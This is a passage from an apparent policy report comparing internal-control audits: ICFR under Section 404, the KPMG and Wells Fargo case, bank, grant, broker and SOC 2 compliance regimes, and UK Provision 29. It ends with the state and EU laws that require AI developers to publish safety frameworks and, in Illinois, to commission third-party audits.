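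Doughtie (2016) acknowledged that KPMG had learned of some of the misconduct during its audits. Its staff had interviewed the bank's investigators, lawyers and chief auditor, and read reports to the directors' audit committee. They knew that in 2013 the bank had begun investigating "simulated funding" in Southern California, in which employees put money into a new account to make it look as if the customer was using it. The bank dismissed a number of people over this, including branch managers and an area manager. In 2015 the auditors followed the Los Angeles City Attorney's lawsuit over the sales practices and read a consultant's review of the incentive scheme.

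It is less clear how much KPMG knew about the scale of the problem. Doughtie wrote that the firm had become aware of "instances" of misconduct and had not concluded whether anyone at the bank had misled it about their extent. But she also wrote that KPMG had found nothing it knew that the bank's executives did not also know.

### KPMG's defence of its opinions

Doughtie gave three reasons why the misconduct did not affect KPMG's opinion on ICFR:

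1. Opening an extra account did not change the bank's financial statements, which report only total deposits. If an employee moved $200 of a customer's $1,000 into a second account, the bank still held $1,000.
2. The fees that customers paid on these accounts were too small to matter. A consultant put them at less than $5 million over five years, and the CFPB at less than $2.5 million. The bank's net income in 2015 alone was about $23 billion.
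3. None of the people involved worked in financial reporting or could influence it.

Given the facts known at the time, this argument is sound under AS 2201, because errors of this size would not be material. The $5 million is about 0.02 per cent of one year's net income, and the $190 million in fines and restitution is less than 1 per cent. The bank had to record those costs properly, but that did not put its controls over selling accounts within the scope of the audit.

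The same could happen at Harrow Bakeries. Suppose Harrow pays supervisors a bonus for each label check they complete, and they sign for thousands of checks they never made. Harrow has still sold the bread, collected the money and paid the bonuses, so its accounts are correct unless the false claims cost it a material amount that it fails to record. The auditor could learn about the false signatures and still give a clean opinion on ICFR.

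The senators had also asked how good the bank's controls against the misconduct were. Doughtie replied that KPMG had considered them "from a financial reporting perspective", and that they were not key controls from that perspective. Her reply was consistent with the audit's scope, but she did not say whether the controls were any good.

### The critics' objections

Warren and Markey were not satisfied, and in April 2017 they wrote to the PCAOB. They objected that KPMG had "failed to prevent or even publicly disclose the fraud" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Raise Concerns with Accounting Regulator about Wells Fargo Auditor KPMG*, 2017). They asked whether KPMG's decisions were consistent with the PCAOB's rules, and whether those rules made auditors responsible for reporting their clients' illegal acts.

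The complaint about disclosure is mainly about the scope of the audit. An ICFR opinion does not report every illegal act the auditor comes across. The bank's executives and directors already knew about the investigation and the lawsuit, and according to Doughtie, so did the press. The senators' office also claimed that KPMG had not addressed the misconduct in its audit work, but Doughtie had described how the audit team analysed the misconduct's possible effect on the accounts.

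The senators had a better argument about who was responsible. According to their office, a committee of the bank's independent directors had by then finished an investigation and found that the bank's corporate structure and misconduct by its top executives had caused the problem. This weakens Doughtie's third reason, because top executives can influence financial reporting even if they do not work in the finance department.

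The committee's finding means that the small size of the fees was not enough to show that KPMG's opinions were right. It does not prove them wrong, because executives who tolerate a harmful sales scheme will not necessarily falsify the accounts. Doughtie wrote before the investigation ended, and said that KPMG would take the results into account.

The SEC's chief accountant later gave some support to this kind of criticism in *The Importance of a Comprehensive Risk Assessment by Auditors and Management* (2023), although he didn't mention Wells Fargo. He criticised managers and auditors who treat problems outside financial reporting as isolated incidents, such as a data breach in a system outside ICFR or a regulator's repeated finding on a non-financial matter. He wanted them to look for the root cause and ask whether it also affects ICFR. For example, a company that ignores repeated warnings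 from a safety regulator may also ignore warnings about its accounts, because the same people handle both.

The statement is a staff view with no legal force, and it does not change the definition of a material weakness. An auditor who followed it could still give a clean opinion after finding that the root cause did not threaten the accounts, however much the original problem had harmed customers.

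### Inventory and efficiency

Most of the research on what an ICFR opinion shows about a company's operations tests the claim that a company with weak financial controls probably has weaker operations too. This is different from claiming that a company with sound financial controls probably has sound operations.

The first claim is plausible because managers often use the same records as the accountants. If Harrow's records show 40 tonnes of flour when the warehouse holds only 25, its accounts are wrong and its purchasing manager will order too little. Feng, Li and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting affect a Firm's Operations?* by comparing companies that had inventory-related material weaknesses with companies whose ICFR was effective.

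The companies with weaknesses had lower inventory turnover, which is roughly how many times a year a company uses up its stock. If Harrow uses $60 million of ingredients a year and keeps $5 million in its warehouse, its turnover is 12. If poor records lead it to keep $6 million there, its turnover falls to 10, and more of the stock may go stale. The companies with weaknesses were also more likely to report that their inventory had lost value. Turnover rose at companies that fixed weaknesses in how they tracked inventory.

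These results fit the idea that bad records lead to bad decisions, but they do not rule out other explanations. For example, poor warehouse management could cause both the accounting errors and the excess stock, and a new manager could then fix both.

Cheng, Goh and Kim (2018), in *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency*, looked at companies' operations as a whole, using 24,462 annual observations from 4,300 listed companies between 2004 and 2013. They measured efficiency by how much revenue a company earned from seven inputs, such as equipment, production costs, overheads and research. The most efficient companies in each industry scored 1, and the others scored lower the further they fell short of them.

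Companies with a material weakness had an average efficiency score of 0.572, compared with 0.663 for the rest. Much of this gap reflected other differences, since the companies with weaknesses were smaller and younger and had less spare cash. Once the researchers controlled for these differences and for the previous year's efficiency, a company with a weakness ranked about two percentiles lower in its industry, for example 56th instead of 58th. The gap was larger for weaknesses likely to affect many of the company's records, such as faulty computer systems or a shortage of competent accountants.

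The researchers also followed 915 companies that had reported at least one weakness. Efficiency improved more at companies that fixed their weaknesses than at the others. Following the same companies over time gives better evidence than comparing different companies, because it removes the effect of company traits that stay the same. It still cannot separate the effect of better controls from that of other changes made at the same time, such as hiring a more capable finance director.

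The timing is ambiguous too. *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency*, an earlier version of the study by Kim and Goh, found that companies were already less efficient in the years before they disclosed a weakness. They may have had the weakness all along without reporting it, or some other problem may have first reduced their efficiency and then damaged their accounting.

Cheng and colleagues cite a survey of 2,901 corporate insiders in which managers did not believe that Section 404 had made their companies' operations more efficient. The managers may have been wrong, since an average difference of two percentiles would be hard to notice from inside a single company.

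Even if better financial controls make companies more efficient, efficiency in this sense is a poor guide to safety or legal compliance. If Harrow stopped checking its labels, it would sell the same amount of bread at a slightly lower cost, so its score would rise until the lack of checks began to cost it money. The score also depends on revenue and cost figures from the company's own accounts, which are less reliable when its ICFR is weak. And the sample excludes financial companies, including banks like Wells Fargo.

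### Data breaches

Data security is closer to safety, because a breach can harm people outside the company. The audit can also reveal some security flaws. If a company keeps its sales records and its customers' addresses on the same computer system, an auditor who tests who can change the sales records may find a flaw that also exposes the addresses.

Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied whether better audits lead to fewer breaches. She matched 1,214 breaches to 524 listed companies, using breach records that began in 2005 and audit data up to 2016. About a quarter of the breaches involved hacking or malware, and the rest were failures inside companies, such as lost laptops and data sent to the wrong person.

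A simple comparison would be misleading, because careful companies may choose better auditors. Liu therefore looked at two kinds of improvement in auditing that the companies had not chosen:

- The PCAOB inspected different accounting firms for the first time in different years. After an inspection, the firm's clients were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach in a given year, a relative fall of about 20 per cent.
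- When one client of an accounting firm had a breach, the firm could learn from it. Its clients in other states later became 0.7 percentage points less likely to have one, a relative fall of about 40 per cent. This took at least two years.

The first result is weaker. It was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level and came mainly from small accounting firms. It also began to appear a year before the inspections, so something else may have contributed. The second result could also reflect other changes in the states where the clients were based. The published version, Liu (2025), still concludes that better auditing reduces breaches.

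Liu's findings concern the quality of the audit, not its result. After accounting firms learned from a breach, their clients reported more weaknesses in internal control but had fewer breaches. The clients probably reported more weaknesses because the auditors were looking harder. A company with a newly reported weakness may therefore be getting safer, while another may have a clean opinion because its auditor did not look closely.

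In *Cyber security Incidents and Audit Quality*, Rosati et al. (2020) compared US companies that had suffered a security breach with similar companies that had not, and found no decline in audit quality after the breach. Several common measures of quality improved. For instance, breached companies became less likely to report very small profits, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures to avoid a loss. Auditors may have been more careful after the breach, so this does not show that the companies' financial controls were sound beforehand. But it does suggest that financial reporting need not get worse after a serious failure in data security.

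### Workplace injuries

*Information quality and workplace safety* (2022) provides the closest evidence on physical safety. It compares the quality of companies' internal information with injury records from the federal workplace safety regulator. Companies with better information had significantly lower injury rates. The sample covered 1,300 companies, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *More Rigorous Accounting Leads to Fewer Workplace Injuries, Study Finds* (2022), and the injury data ran from 2002 to 2011.

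ICFR was only one part of this comparison. The measures of information quality listed in Risk & Insurance's *An Unexpected Approach to Worker Safety* included no internal control weaknesses, accurate profit forecasts, prompt announcements of results, no corrections to past accounts, and the use of software that links a company's departments. A company could do well on most of these and still have a material weakness, so the overall result doesn't show how much safer a company with effective ICFR is.

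Danye Wang, one of the researchers, told CPA Practice Advisor that rigorous accounting shows managers the full cost of injuries, including legal and reputational costs, and so how much money they can save by preventing them. The effect was stronger at companies where head office made more of the decisions, which fits this explanation because head office depends on reports from its plants.

If Wang is right, the effect should be strongest for harms that the company pays for. Harrow loses working hours and may face a claim when a dough mixer injures an employee, so better accounts would give its managers a reason to fit a guard. If a customer has a mild allergic reaction and never finds out which food caused it, Harrow pays nothing, so even accurate accounts would give its managers no reason to improve the labels.

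### What a clean opinion adds

The evidence moderately supports the claim that companies with weak financial controls also have weaker operations, at least for inventory and efficiency. There is much less support for the claim that sound financial controls indicate sound operations. If companies with weak controls are worse than average, the rest must be better than average, but only very slightly, because most companies have clean opinions.

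The efficiency scores from Cheng and colleagues show how little a finding of no material weakness should change an estimate of a company's efficiency. Only 6.9 per cent of their observations involved a material weakness, and the average score for the whole sample was 0.657. Learning that a company has a material weakness should lower the estimate of its score by 0.085, to 0.572. Learning that it has none should raise the estimate by only 0.006, to 0.663.

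A clean opinion would be of limited use even if the link were strong. Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 bakeries have a material weakness, and that having one doubles the risk of a serious labelling failure from 10 to 20 per cent. Then 14 of those 70 bakeries have a failure, as do 93 of the 930 with clean opinions. A supermarket that bought only from bakeries with clean opinions would reduce the risk per supplier from 10.7 to 10 per cent and avoid only 14 of the 107 bakeries with failures.

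Some companies with clean opinions also have weak financial controls that nobody has found. Calvin (2017) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors miss most material weaknesses. If so, the studies above may understate the link between financial controls and operations, because they count some companies with weak controls as sound. A customer or investor who sees a clean opinion also cannot be sure that the company's financial controls are effective, let alone its other controls.

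## Audits and reports that take compliance or operations as their scope

US bank managers report every year on whether their bank obeyed certain banking laws, auditors of federal grants give opinions on compliance with grant rules, and accountants test technology companies' controls against the promises those companies make to customers. None of these arrangements could use the materiality threshold for financial statements unchanged, and for each one, someone had to decide which rules or promises to include.

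### Compliance and control over compliance

An accountant can attest either that a company obeyed a rule or that its controls give reasonable assurance that it will. These conclusions can differ. Suppose Harrow Bakeries' supervisor stops comparing labels with recipes in January, but no recipe changes all year. Every label is correct, so Harrow complies with allergen law even though its control over compliance has failed. The next year the supervisor makes every comparison, but one night a worker loads the wrong roll of labels and 600 loaves leave without a sesame warning. Harrow has broken the law, but its controls might still be effective, because reasonable assurance allows for occasional failures.

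COSO argued in 1992 that reporting on controls directs attention to prevention. Harrow's first year supports this. Every label was correct that year, so a report on the labels alone would have given managers no reason to restart the checks. A report on the controls would have shown that the checks had stopped and that the labels were correct only by luck.

Testing controls also works better than inspecting the product when failures are rare. If 100 of Harrow's 100 million loaves have the wrong label, an accountant who inspects 60 loaves has almost no chance of finding one. But if the supervisor skipped a third of the label checks, a sample of 60 checks would almost certainly include some that were skipped.

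Actual breaches still matter, partly because they can show that a control does not work even when staff perform it faithfully. If Harrow's recipe database omits an ingredient, the supervisor can compare every label with it and still approve the wrong label each time. Customers also care more whether the bread is safe than whether someone signed a form. An auditor who tests both the controls and compliance can check the results of each test against the other.

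### Bank managers and the designated laws

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA) followed a long run of bank failures. GAO counted about 2,700 failures of banks and savings institutions since 1980, which cost roughly $200 billion, and found that many of the institutions had serious control problems, including violations of law. The Act required larger banks to report both on their controls over financial reporting and on their compliance with safety and soundness laws that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) would designate.

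The FDIC designated laws in only two areas: dividend restrictions and loans to insiders, such as a bank's directors and executives. Both concern ways people who control or own a bank can take money out of it. These laws are a small part of banking law, so managers and accountants knew exactly what to check.

The FDIC (1995) explained that the bank's independent accountant had to carry out procedures agreed with the agency to determine whether the bank had complied. In such work, the accountant follows a list of steps and reports the findings, but gives no overall opinion. For example, the accountant might select ten loans to directors and report that the board had approved nine of them, leaving the reader to decide how much the missing approval mattered.

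The accountant's role lasted only a few years. The FDIC simplified the procedures for about 1,000 institutions from April 1996 and separately asked Congress to abolish them. Its chairman, Helfer (1995), had already told a Senate subcommittee in *S. 650, the Economic Growth and Regulatory Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995* that the agency supported abolishing them.

Cost was the main argument, although the costs the FDIC reported were modest. In an informal survey of 61 banks, the median cost of the accountant's work on internal control and compliance together was $3,000 a year, or 0.28 per cent of net income. The median for consumer credit disclosures was $10,000. The survey is a rough guide, because it included banks with as little as $4.6 million in assets and the requirement applied only to banks with at least $500 million. Helfer was more concerned about the combined burden of many small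 requirements than about any single one.

The GAO had opposed an earlier attempt to cut back the 1991 Act. Its *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1993) called proposals to change the safety and soundness requirements misguided. The GAO objected to weakening the reforms in general, so its opposition is not evidence that the accountants' compliance procedures had worked.

Congress repealed the procedures in 1996, and the FDIC removed them from its rules effective January 1998. The FDIC's *Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements* (1997) kept the managers' yearly assessment of compliance. A later revision, the FDIC's *Annual Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements* (2009), also required managers to state a conclusion in that assessment and disclose any noncompliance.

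Under the guidance in the current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements* (2026), managers should disclose the number or frequency of breaches in each area, their nature and severity, and the dollar amounts, but need not name the people involved. The report is public. The rule does not need a severity threshold because managers disclose every breach.

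These disclosures concern compliance itself, so a bank whose directors happened not to borrow could truthfully report full compliance even if it had no procedure for approving loans to directors.

The FDIC also interprets financial reporting controls more broadly than COSO did. In its guidelines, it expects management's report to cover controls on loan underwriting, the process by which a bank decides whether to lend. The bank in COSO's example, which lent by intuition but recorded its losses correctly, might therefore have to report a weakness under these guidelines. But the accountant only has to determine whether policies for safeguarding assets exist, not attest that they are adequate.

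Since January 2026, the FDIC has required an outside audit of financial reporting controls only at banks with at least $5 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, according to Crowe's *Relief With Responsibility*. Managers must file a compliance report at banks with at least $1 billion. The managers of an unlisted bank with $3 billion in assets must therefore report publicly on insider loans and dividends, but FDIC rules don't require an accountant to attest to any of the bank's controls.

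### The Single Audit of federal grants

The Single Audit is an organisation-wide audit of state and local governments, universities and charities that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year. Congress created it in 1984 so that a city with grants from several agencies would not need a separate audit for each. The auditor examines both the organisation's accounts and its compliance with the rules attached to its main grants.

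The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending for the president, publishes a Compliance Supplement that lists twelve types of requirement for auditors to test, including who is eligible for help, which costs are allowable and how to choose contractors. Federal agencies select no more than six of these for each programme in the Supplement, a limit that OMB's *Background, Purpose, and Applicability* (2024) calls the "six-requirement maximum". Auditors must use the Supplement (OMB, *Background, Purpose, and Applicability*, 2025), and following it satisfies their duty to identify the relevant requirements.

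Suppose a school district spends $6 million of federal money on free meals, some of it on Harrow's bread. The auditor would work through these steps:

1. Decide, from its size and risk, whether the meals programme is a "major program" that needs testing this year.
2. Look up the selected requirements, such as that only children from low-income families may eat free.
3. Test the controls over each requirement, for instance whether a second employee reviewed the applications.
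4. Test compliance directly, by checking whether children who received free meals qualified for them.

The auditor gives an opinion on whether the district complied with the requirements for the programme. The auditor normally gives no opinion on whether the district's controls were effective, but does describe the testing of controls and report any serious weaknesses.

This difference affects how much work the auditor does on controls. Under *Standards and scope of audit* (2026) in the Code of Federal Regulations, an auditor who expects the controls over a requirement to be ineffective does not have to test them. The auditor must report a deficiency, assume the highest level of risk, and consider doing more compliance testing. This is sensible when the goal is an opinion on compliance, because testing a control that nobody expects to work would add little.

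The organisation must maintain effective control over compliance, but has some freedom in how it does so. The 2025 Supplement recommends COSO's framework or the GAO's version for government, without requiring either. It also warns auditors not to treat its sample controls as a checklist, because an organisation could lack some or all of them and still have adequate control.

In grant audits, auditing standards define a material weakness as a reasonable possibility that controls will fail to prevent, or detect and correct in time, material noncompliance with a type of requirement. This gives grant audits the threshold that COSO had found missing for compliance in general. *Audit findings* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, specifies that the auditor makes this judgement separately for each type of requirement in each major programme.

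Measuring an error against a single programme instead of the whole budget makes the threshold much stricter. If the school district has a total budget of $300 million and spends $400,000 on meals for children who did not qualify, the error is about 0.13 per cent of its budget and might not matter to its accounts. But it is nearly 7 per cent of the meals programme, which could well be material noncompliance with the eligibility rule.

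Even a small lapse can lead to a serious audit finding. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 13629* reproduces an auditor's report on a city that paid a contractor $107,174 in 2022 without first checking whether the government had barred that contractor from federal work. The auditor called this a material weakness that led to material noncompliance. The city broke the rule by failing to check, regardless of whether the contractor was barred.

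Auditors must separately report questioned costs that exceed $25,000 for a type of requirement. They must also give the cause of each finding, say whether it is isolated or systemic, and identify findings repeated from the previous year. A reader learns much more about a weakness from these details than from an adverse opinion alone.

Most of these judgements still involve money, but some grant rules concern physical safety. For federal housing vouchers, which help poor families pay rent, the Supplement has included tests of whether the local housing agency inspected homes and made landlords repair dangerous faults in time. An accountant can do these tests from the agency's inspection records, without having to judge whether the wiring is safe, because the housing department has already defined a safe home and set deadlines for repairs.

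Government rules can require a wide audit without ensuring that auditors carry it out properly. Federal inspectors general reviewed a sample of Single Audits and estimated, in a study published in 2007, that only about 49 per cent were acceptable. Common faults included a lack of evidence that auditors had understood or tested the controls over compliance.

The audits also depend on OMB to publish the criteria on time. CBIZ's *Preparing for 2026 Single Audit Changes* (2026) reports that the 2025 Supplement appeared only in late November 2025, and that OMB had not issued the next one by late July 2026. According to Schneider Downs (2026), auditors could not issue final reports for organisations with financial years ending after 30 June until OMB issued it. The National Association of Counties' *Congress passes short-term funding bill, keeping the federal government funded* (2026) reports that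 OMB has also proposed rewriting the wider rules for federal grants, but that Congress delayed the change in the bill.

### Brokers' controls over customers' assets

The closest match to Section 404 outside financial reporting is the compliance report that the SEC requires from some brokers. Under Rule 17a-5, which the SEC amended in 2013, a broker that holds customers' cash or securities must report every year on its control over compliance with four sets of rules:

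- the net capital rule, which requires the broker to hold enough liquid assets to pay its debts;
- the customer protection rule, which includes a duty to keep a reserve of cash or government securities in a special bank account for customers;
- the rule that the broker must count the securities it holds every quarter;
- the rules on sending customers statements of their accounts.

The broker must state whether its control over compliance was effective throughout the year and at year-end, and whether it met the capital and reserve requirements on the last day of the year. An independent accountant examines these statements under a PCAOB standard and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. The examination therefore covers control over compliance and, for the most important requirements, compliance itself.

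For the capital and reserve requirements, the SEC defined a material weakness as a reasonable possibility that the broker's controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect any breach. For the remaining rules, only a possible breach "to a material extent" counts.

Suppose a broker has to keep $80 million in its reserve account, and a fault in its weekly calculation could easily lead it to deposit only $79 million. In an audit of a large broker's financial statements, a $1 million error might be too small to matter. In a compliance audit, the fault is a material weakness, because customers could be $1 million short if the broker failed. Sending a handful of account statements a day late would probably not be a material weakness.

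The report also covers the whole year, whereas an opinion on ICFR applies only to the last day. A broker that finds a material weakness in March and fixes it by December may not say that its controls were effective throughout the year. It must describe the weakness, though it may say that its controls were effective at year-end.

The SEC could set such a strict threshold because the capital and reserve requirements produce a number that the broker either meets or misses. The SEC had also decided that no shortfall was acceptable, so accountants did not have to decide that themselves. A similar threshold would be much harder to apply to a rule that brokers must treat customers fairly.

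Brokers that do not hold customers' assets generally file a shorter report explaining why they are exempt. The accountant reviews that report rather than examining it, which involves less work and gives less assurance.

PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found deficiencies even in the stronger examinations, including in how accountants tested important controls. The examinations are also narrow in scope, so a broker with excellent controls over its reserve account could pass even if its staff sold customers unsuitable investments.

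### SOC 2 and a company's own commitments

A SOC (System and Organization Controls) 2 report covers the controls of a company that provides a service to other businesses, such as storing their data. The AICPA designed this kind of report. No general law requires one, and companies usually pay for one because their customers ask for it before signing a contract.

Suppose Harrow's payroll contractor holds the addresses and bank details of 900 bakery workers. The audit of Harrow's ICFR covers the contractor's work on wages. But the workers care more about whether a thief could get their bank details, and a SOC 2 report can cover that kind of risk.

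The contractor writes a description of its system, including its main commitments to customers. The accountant then tests the contractor's controls against AICPA criteria in up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, but the contractor chooses whether to include the others. The AICPA built the criteria around the principles in COSO's 2013 framework, so they cover things like board oversight as well as passwords.

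In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A clean Type 2 opinion means the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments and system requirements, judged by the AICPA's criteria.

The company's choice of commitments therefore limits the conclusion. Suppose one payroll contractor commits to restoring its service within four hours and another commits to five days. Both receive clean opinions because their controls fit their commitments. If both services fail the day before payday, only the first contractor's customers can pay their workers on time.

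The contractor also chooses which categories and systems the report covers. It could leave out privacy, or include its payroll software but not the separate system that stores scanned passports. It could also exclude a subcontractor that runs its computers. The description must disclose such exclusions, but a customer who sees only a SOC 2 badge on a website will not know about them.

The AICPA's criteria set a minimum. A company that promised customers almost nothing about security would still need to assess its risks, control access to its systems and respond to incidents. The accountant must also object if the description is misleading. But many criteria refer to the company's own objectives, and the accountant does not decide whether five days is an acceptable time to be without payroll. An audit of an AI developer's safety framework would face the same difficulty, because the framework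 is also a set of commitments the company writes for itself.

There is no fixed equivalent of a material weakness. The accountant judges whether the failures were serious enough that the company lacked reasonable assurance of meeting its commitments under a criterion, and if so, qualifies the opinion. A Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and results, even if the opinion is clean. For example, Harrow might read that 2 of 40 employees who left the contractor still had access to the payroll system a week later, and could then ask what those two people could see.

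These details mainly help customers who know enough to interpret them and have enough bargaining power to demand better commitments. The company may share the full report only with a restricted group, such as existing and prospective customers. Harrow's workers, whose bank details are at risk, would not normally receive it.

### Provision 29 and the UK board's declaration

UK boards have the widest of these duties. In 2024 the Financial Reporting Council gave the UK Corporate Governance Code a new Provision 29, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. The board should review the company's risk management and internal control at least once a year, including "all material controls", whether financial, operational, reporting or compliance. It should then declare in the annual report whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date.

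The board should also describe any material control that was not working effectively on that date, and what the company has done or will do about it. If Harrow were listed in London and its board considered the allergen label check a material control, the directors would have to disclose that one of the four plants had stopped doing it.

Under the Code, each board decides which controls are material to its own company. Neither the Code nor its guidance contains a fixed list, but the guidance suggests that boards consider risks such as fraud, cyberattacks and threats to the company's survival. Two bakeries with identical plants could therefore disagree on whether allergen controls are material and both follow the Code. The board also chooses the framework for its review, which can be COSO's or another.

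Companies do not have to obtain outside assurance on the declaration. The auditor of the accounts reads it and considers whether it conflicts with the accounts or with what the auditor learned during the audit, but does not test all the controls behind it. A board may pay for more assurance. The Code works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a board can decline to make the declaration if it gives its reasons.

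UK boards have reviewed operational and compliance controls since the late 1990s, but previously they only had to report that they had done so. The main change is that they must now state a conclusion. In 2021 the government consulted on stronger measures, including a formal auditor's opinion on financial reporting controls, but it later left the matter to the Code.

Companies whose financial year matches the calendar year will make their first declarations in annual reports published from early 2027, so it is too early to know how boards will use them. Those reports should show how many boards disclose ineffective controls, and whether the controls they call material include any that mainly protect customers or workers.

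US federal agencies have a similarly broad duty. A 1982 law requires agency heads to report on internal control every year, and the GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (1999) covers operations, financial reporting and compliance. Here too, managers assess their own organisation's controls, and no general rule requires an outside opinion on all three categories.

### Whether wider scope meant weaker assurance

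The table compares these arrangements with the Section 404 audit.

| Regime | Objective | Criteria | Severity threshold | Who concludes what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404(b) | Reliable financial statements | COSO's framework or another recognised one | Reasonable possibility of a material misstatement | An auditor gives an opinion on the controls |
| FDICIA, designated laws | Compliance with rules on insider loans and dividends | The laws themselves | None; managers disclose every breach | Managers state whether the bank complied; no accountant attests |
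| Single Audit | Compliance with the rules of major grant programmes | Requirements listed in OMB's Supplement | Reasonable possibility of material noncompliance with one type of requirement | An auditor gives an opinion on compliance and reports weaknesses in controls |
| Rule 17a-5 compliance report | Protection of customers' assets and the broker's ability to pay its debts | Four sets of financial rules | Reasonable possibility of any breach of the capital or reserve requirements, or a material breach of the others | An accountant gives an opinion on the broker's statements about controls and compliance |
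| SOC 2, Type 2 | The company's commitments to its customers | The AICPA's criteria, applied to those commitments | The accountant's judgement | An accountant gives an opinion on the controls over a period |
| Provision 29 | All objectives with material controls | The board's choice | The board's choice | The board declares whether the controls were effective; no outside opinion |

Moving the scope away from financial reporting did not in itself weaken the assurance. Outside auditors give an opinion on brokers' compliance reports much like the one under Section 404, with a stricter threshold for the most important rules. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant also gives an opinion on controls, but the company has more say over what that opinion means.

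The UK regime has the widest scope and the weakest outside assurance, because boards must consider every material control but no outsider has to test their conclusion. The Single Audit has a narrower scope and more outside assurance. An outside auditor gives an opinion on compliance but usually not on controls, and for most programmes the government limits the compliance audit to six types of requirement. An accountant can test a few rules thoroughly at a reasonable cost, but nobody has shown how to give a useful opinion on all of a large company's objectives at once.

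Congress removed the outside accountant's role in checking banks' compliance with the designated laws, even though those laws covered only two subjects. Lawmakers may have thought they were losing little, because the accountant had never given an opinion on compliance and the FDIC already had its own examiners.

Rule 17a-5 is therefore a better model than Provision 29 for a single serious danger, such as undeclared allergens. Under Provision 29, the board's declaration would cover allergens only if the directors considered them material, and customers would have to trust the directors' own assessment.

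## What current laws and outside reviews of AI developers examine

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to examine how they meet their legal safety duties. Other laws already require developers to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how the company tests models for severe risks and what it will do at stated risk levels. Some developers have also voluntarily let outsiders review their safety work.

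Under COSO's categories, keeping the risk from its models low is an operations objective for an AI developer, publishing true statements about that risk is a reporting objective, and following the law is a compliance objective. Current laws deal mostly with compliance. Outside reviews have mostly assessed how high the risk is and whether the developer's published claims about it are sound.

### Laws that rely on the developer's own framework

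California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train the most computationally demanding models. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it decides on mitigations, and what internal governance it uses to make sure staff carry out these processes.

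COSO's compliance category covers laws and regulations, so a company's own policy would normally fall outside it. But California law now requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which makes following the framework a compliance objective. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds, and one with lax thresholds can comply fully while accepting a high level of risk.

SB 53 also covers reporting. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable at the time. This goes further than the securities rules on disclosure controls because it applies to statements on a developer's own website.

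Nobody outside the company has to check any of this before publication. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier California proposals would have made third-party audits compulsory, but the final law was narrower. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, so readers can at least see whether anyone independent was involved.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, is close to California's law and likewise requires no outside audit. DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that their definitions and enforcement mechanisms are nearly identical.

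The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter goes further into operations than the US laws do. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the chapter must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. It must also reassess its framework at least once a year, checking whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

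The developer makes that yearly assessment itself, but the chapter generally requires independent evaluators to test the model. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find anyone qualified. Independent evaluators might discover that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen without discovering that the company had skipped its own tests on the previous model.

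### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the third-party safety audits it requires start a year later. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out the scope. Beginning on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the developer must hire an independent third party every year for two tasks:

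- an audit of the developer's compliance with the Act;
- an assessment of its internal controls for compliance.

Greenberg Traurig writes that the auditor's report must "evaluate substantial compliance with the Act and assess internal controls". The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, these two bodies enforce the law, and private individuals cannot sue under it.

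The scope therefore covers both compliance and control over compliance, as the SEC requires for brokers that hold customers' assets. It also covers the developer's framework, because the Act requires the developer to comply with it.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model for knowledge of bioweapons before release, and to having a second team review the results. The auditor would check whether the tests took place and whether the review would catch a model released without testing. If the test was so easy that it could not reveal a dangerous model, and the framework did not specify how hard it had to be, the auditor might have no breach to report.

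An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, introduced in 2025, would have had an auditor report each year only on whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol. The 2026 Act adds the developer's other legal duties and, more importantly, its controls. Under the earlier bill, an auditor could have reported full compliance even if the company had complied by luck.

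"Substantial" compliance implies that minor breaches don't matter, but auditors will need to agree on which breaches are minor. They will also need a way to separate serious control weaknesses from trivial ones. The difficulty of doing so led COSO to leave compliance out of public reports in 1992.

The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those standards cover matters such as planning and evidence, but not how to judge whether a bioweapons test is any good. The Act therefore also requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so accountants cannot do the work alone.

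### California's rules for auditors

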